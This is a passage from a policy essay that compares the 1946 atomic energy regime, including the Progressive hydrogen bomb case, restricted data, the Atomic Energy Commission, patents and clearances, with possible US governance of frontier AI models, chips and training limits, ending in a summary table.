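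On March 26 Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish while the case continued. Such an order is called a prior restraint, and courts almost never allow one. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Warren thought publishing the hydrogen bomb article met this test. He accepted that some of Morland's information was already public, but he found ideas in the article that were not, and he gave weight to Morland's skill in combining his sources. He compared publication to revealing troop movements in wartime.

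The order kept the article out of print for about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out his own design from public sources. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue. No higher court reviewed Warren's decision. The case left the magazine with about $250,000 in legal costs.

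The lawsuit helped reveal the secret. To persuade the judge, Defense Secretary Harold Brown swore that Morland had correctly described the basic principles of the weapon. Until then, readers could not have been sure that a journalist with little scientific training was right. Energy Department officials still told the House committee that the law had worked, but Representative Paul McCloskey called it "illusory".

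The secrecy rule did not legally depend on state ownership, but in practice it relied on the state already employing nearly everyone who knew the secrets. Most AI researchers, like the journalist Howard Morland, do not work for the state.

A small part of the rule may already apply to AI. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model that explains how to build a nuclear weapon could be communicating restricted data, even if it has only combined public sources as Morland did. If the developer keeps the model on its own computers and filters its answers, perhaps only the answers are secret. Nobody can reliably filter an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so its weights might be secret from the moment they contain the information. This reading is plausible, but it relies on a ruling that binds no other court, and prosecutors would still have to show that the developer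 intended harm or had reason to expect it.

Extending the rule to AI research in general would be much harder. If Congress declared all data on training frontier models secret, the law would cover textbooks, university courses and the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. It could exempt research that was already published, but it would then have to separate new science from new technique, as McMahon's first bill tried to do for physics. That distinction is less clear in AI because a published idea often comes with code that anyone can run.

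Mark and Scher expect courts to treat such a law as a prior restraint. The government would have to show that a particular paper would do direct and immediate damage, which would be hard for most papers on training because they only make models a little better or cheaper. It would have a stronger case against a paper that gave working instructions for attacking a power grid. Warren's decision suggests that a judge may be lenient with the government when the feared harm is enormous, but he was considering a weapon whose effects were well known.

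Secrecy can also reveal what a country is working on. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the research had become secret and urged Stalin to start a bomb project. Foreign governments could also learn from a sudden gap in published AI research, though perhaps less than Flyorov did, since AI companies already withhold much of their work for commercial reasons.

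A narrower rule would cover model weights and details of how companies protect them. Companies already keep these secret and would have a weaker free-speech claim, and nobody would have to decide whether weights counted as basic science. The rule could also require better protection. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. In 2024, no company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs.

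### A commission that answers to Congress

Congress could give an AI commission the structure of the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned an industry, without taking shares in any AI company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already regulates private reactors without owning them. The 1946 Act barred the five commissioners from any other job, gave them staggered terms and allowed the President to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The rival May–Johnson bill would have made the commissioners part-time. Full-time members would be even more useful for AI, because a part-time commission might face a new generation of models every few meetings.

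Commissioners' independence may be harder to protect now than in 1946. The Supreme Court has recently narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal, so a President might be able to replace commissioners who refused to favour a particular company. Fixed terms and Senate confirmation would still give the public more warning than a private letter from the Commerce Department.

An AI commission should have a narrow job, because the Commission's later history shows the problem with a broad one. NRC's *History* says the 1954 law told the Commission both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety, without imposing excessive requirements that would hold back the industry. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the NRC. An AI commission that ran a government laboratory while licensing private competitors would have a worse conflict, because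 it could delay a rival's model to protect its own. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board of technical experts, which could approve or refuse the training of new models, would therefore suit a government laboratory better than the whole industry.

The duty to keep a congressional committee informed also transfers, but an AI commission could tell Congress only what companies had told it or inspectors had found, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission knew about its own plants. Informing Congress would also create a risk of insider trading that did not exist with Oak Ridge, which had no shares to buy. Members of the committee might learn that Anthropic had failed a safety review before its shareholders did, so the law would need strict limits on sharing the information and trading on it.

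### Chips, patents and clearances

Computing power is the best candidate for the state to own, as it once owned all plutonium. The supply is unusually concentrated. Belfield found that each of the dual-use goods on an international list of controlled nuclear exports had between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips had only one to three. But taking title to the chips companies already own would be expropriation on an enormous scale. The government could instead buy new chips and lease them, as the Commission leased reactor fuel, or let companies keep buying chips if they register each one and accept inspection. Registration and inspection would cost the government far less than owning the chips and give it most of the same control.

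The ban on weapons patents would be easy to apply to AI but would accomplish little. Congress could refuse patents on inventions useful only for AI weapons, but most AI methods have other uses, and companies usually protect them as trade secrets. If Congress revoked existing patents, the government would owe compensation, as it did in 1946. The 1946 ban still had effects decades later. The government kept 25 Manhattan Project patent applications in sealed packages for decades, then abandoned them in 1979 because the law did not allow patents on weapons.

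The government could require security clearances for AI companies' staff without owning the companies, since the 1946 Act required them for private licensees too. But the Act let people the Manhattan Project had already cleared keep working while the FBI investigated them. AI companies would have few already-cleared staff who could keep working during investigations, and some of their foreign staff might never qualify. A workable rule would cover only people who can copy the weights of the most capable models or see classified test results. Requiring clearances for everyone else would cause delays and drive away researchers without protecting much.

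### Reserving future models

The government could also leave today's models with their owners and reserve the next ones for itself. Congress would set a level of training above anything yet attempted, forbid private companies to exceed it, and fund a public project to do so. In one respect, this would resemble the 1946 system more closely than any seizure would, because it would restrict models that no company had trained. The 1946 ban on private plants for making bomb material also applied mainly to plants that no company had built.

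Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe both a national project of this kind and a halt, in which nobody would train frontier models until researchers could show that doing so was safe. They prefer an international halt. They think a national project would reduce misuse by limiting access to the technology, but would carry a high risk of war and of losing control of the AI. A halt would need no government laboratory, though an American halt alone would leave foreign developers free to continue.

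Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the President might be able to reserve frontier training for the government without a new law. The allocation power in the Defense Production Act could let the government claim so much computing capacity that nobody else could train a frontier model. No company would change hands, but the result could be similar to nationalization. Mark and Scher, however, read the Act as a way to secure supplies for national defence, and monopolizing computers to keep others from using them would stretch that purpose.

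A ban on training larger models might cost AI companies a lot of money without entitling them to compensation. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more essential work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not owe the owners compensation, partly because it had not occupied or used the mines. An AI company under such a ban would lose less than the mine owners did, since it could still sell its existing models.

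The gold mine order, however, was a temporary wartime measure. A court might be more sympathetic to the companies if a peacetime ban were permanent and the government then entered the same business. Their claim would also be stronger if the ban covered models they had already trained, since they would lose existing property rather than an opportunity. A company whose data centre could only be used for forbidden training could argue that the rule had destroyed all the site's economic value, but most sites could run existing models instead.

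The limit might also have to fall. Better methods let developers produce the same abilities with less computing power, so a fixed limit would gradually allow more capable models. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year. To hold ability constant, a limit of $10^{26}$ operations would after three years have to fall to

$10^{26} \div 2^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{25}$,

which is less than Belfield's figure for GPT-4. A ban that began by reserving the future would then forbid training that companies had done years before, and more of their equipment and research would lose its value.

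Even a ban that required no compensation would hurt many investors. If it halved Anthropic's value of about $2.17 trillion in early December, shareholders would lose more than $1 trillion. In 1946 hardly anyone had invested in private atomic energy. Congress could reduce the loss by announcing the limit well before companies reached it, so investors stopped paying for growth the law would not allow.

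The table sorts the parts of the system by how much they would have to change.

| Result | Part of the system | AI version | Main cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers | Contractor operation | A new government data centre run by a company | Expense; the contractor also sells competing models |
| Transfers | Reporting and inspection | Notice of large training runs, test results, audits of data centres | Inspectors see trade secrets and may miss abilities |
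| Transfers | Full-time commission that informs Congress | An AI regulator that owns no companies | Needs a new law; limited protection from dismissal |
| Transfers | Ban on new weapons patents | No patents on inventions useful only for AI weapons | Little effect |
| Transfers with changes | Licences | Separate approval for training and release, with court review | Delay; free-speech challenges |
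| Transfers with changes | Restricted data | Secrecy for weights and a few dangerous findings | Cannot recover published research |
| Transfers with changes | Staff clearances | Checks only on people with access to weights or classified tests | Excludes some foreign researchers |
| Transfers with changes | Ban on private production | A limit on future private training, with or without a public project | Large losses for investors; compensation if it reaches existing models |
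| Needs expropriation | State ownership of the key material | Government title to chips that companies already own | Compensation for the chips; disruption of ordinary computing |
| Needs expropriation | State ownership of production plants | Government title to existing frontier models and data centres | Compensation; loss of staff and customers |
| Needs expropriation | Revocation of existing patents | Cancelling AI patents that companies already hold | Compensation for little gain in control |
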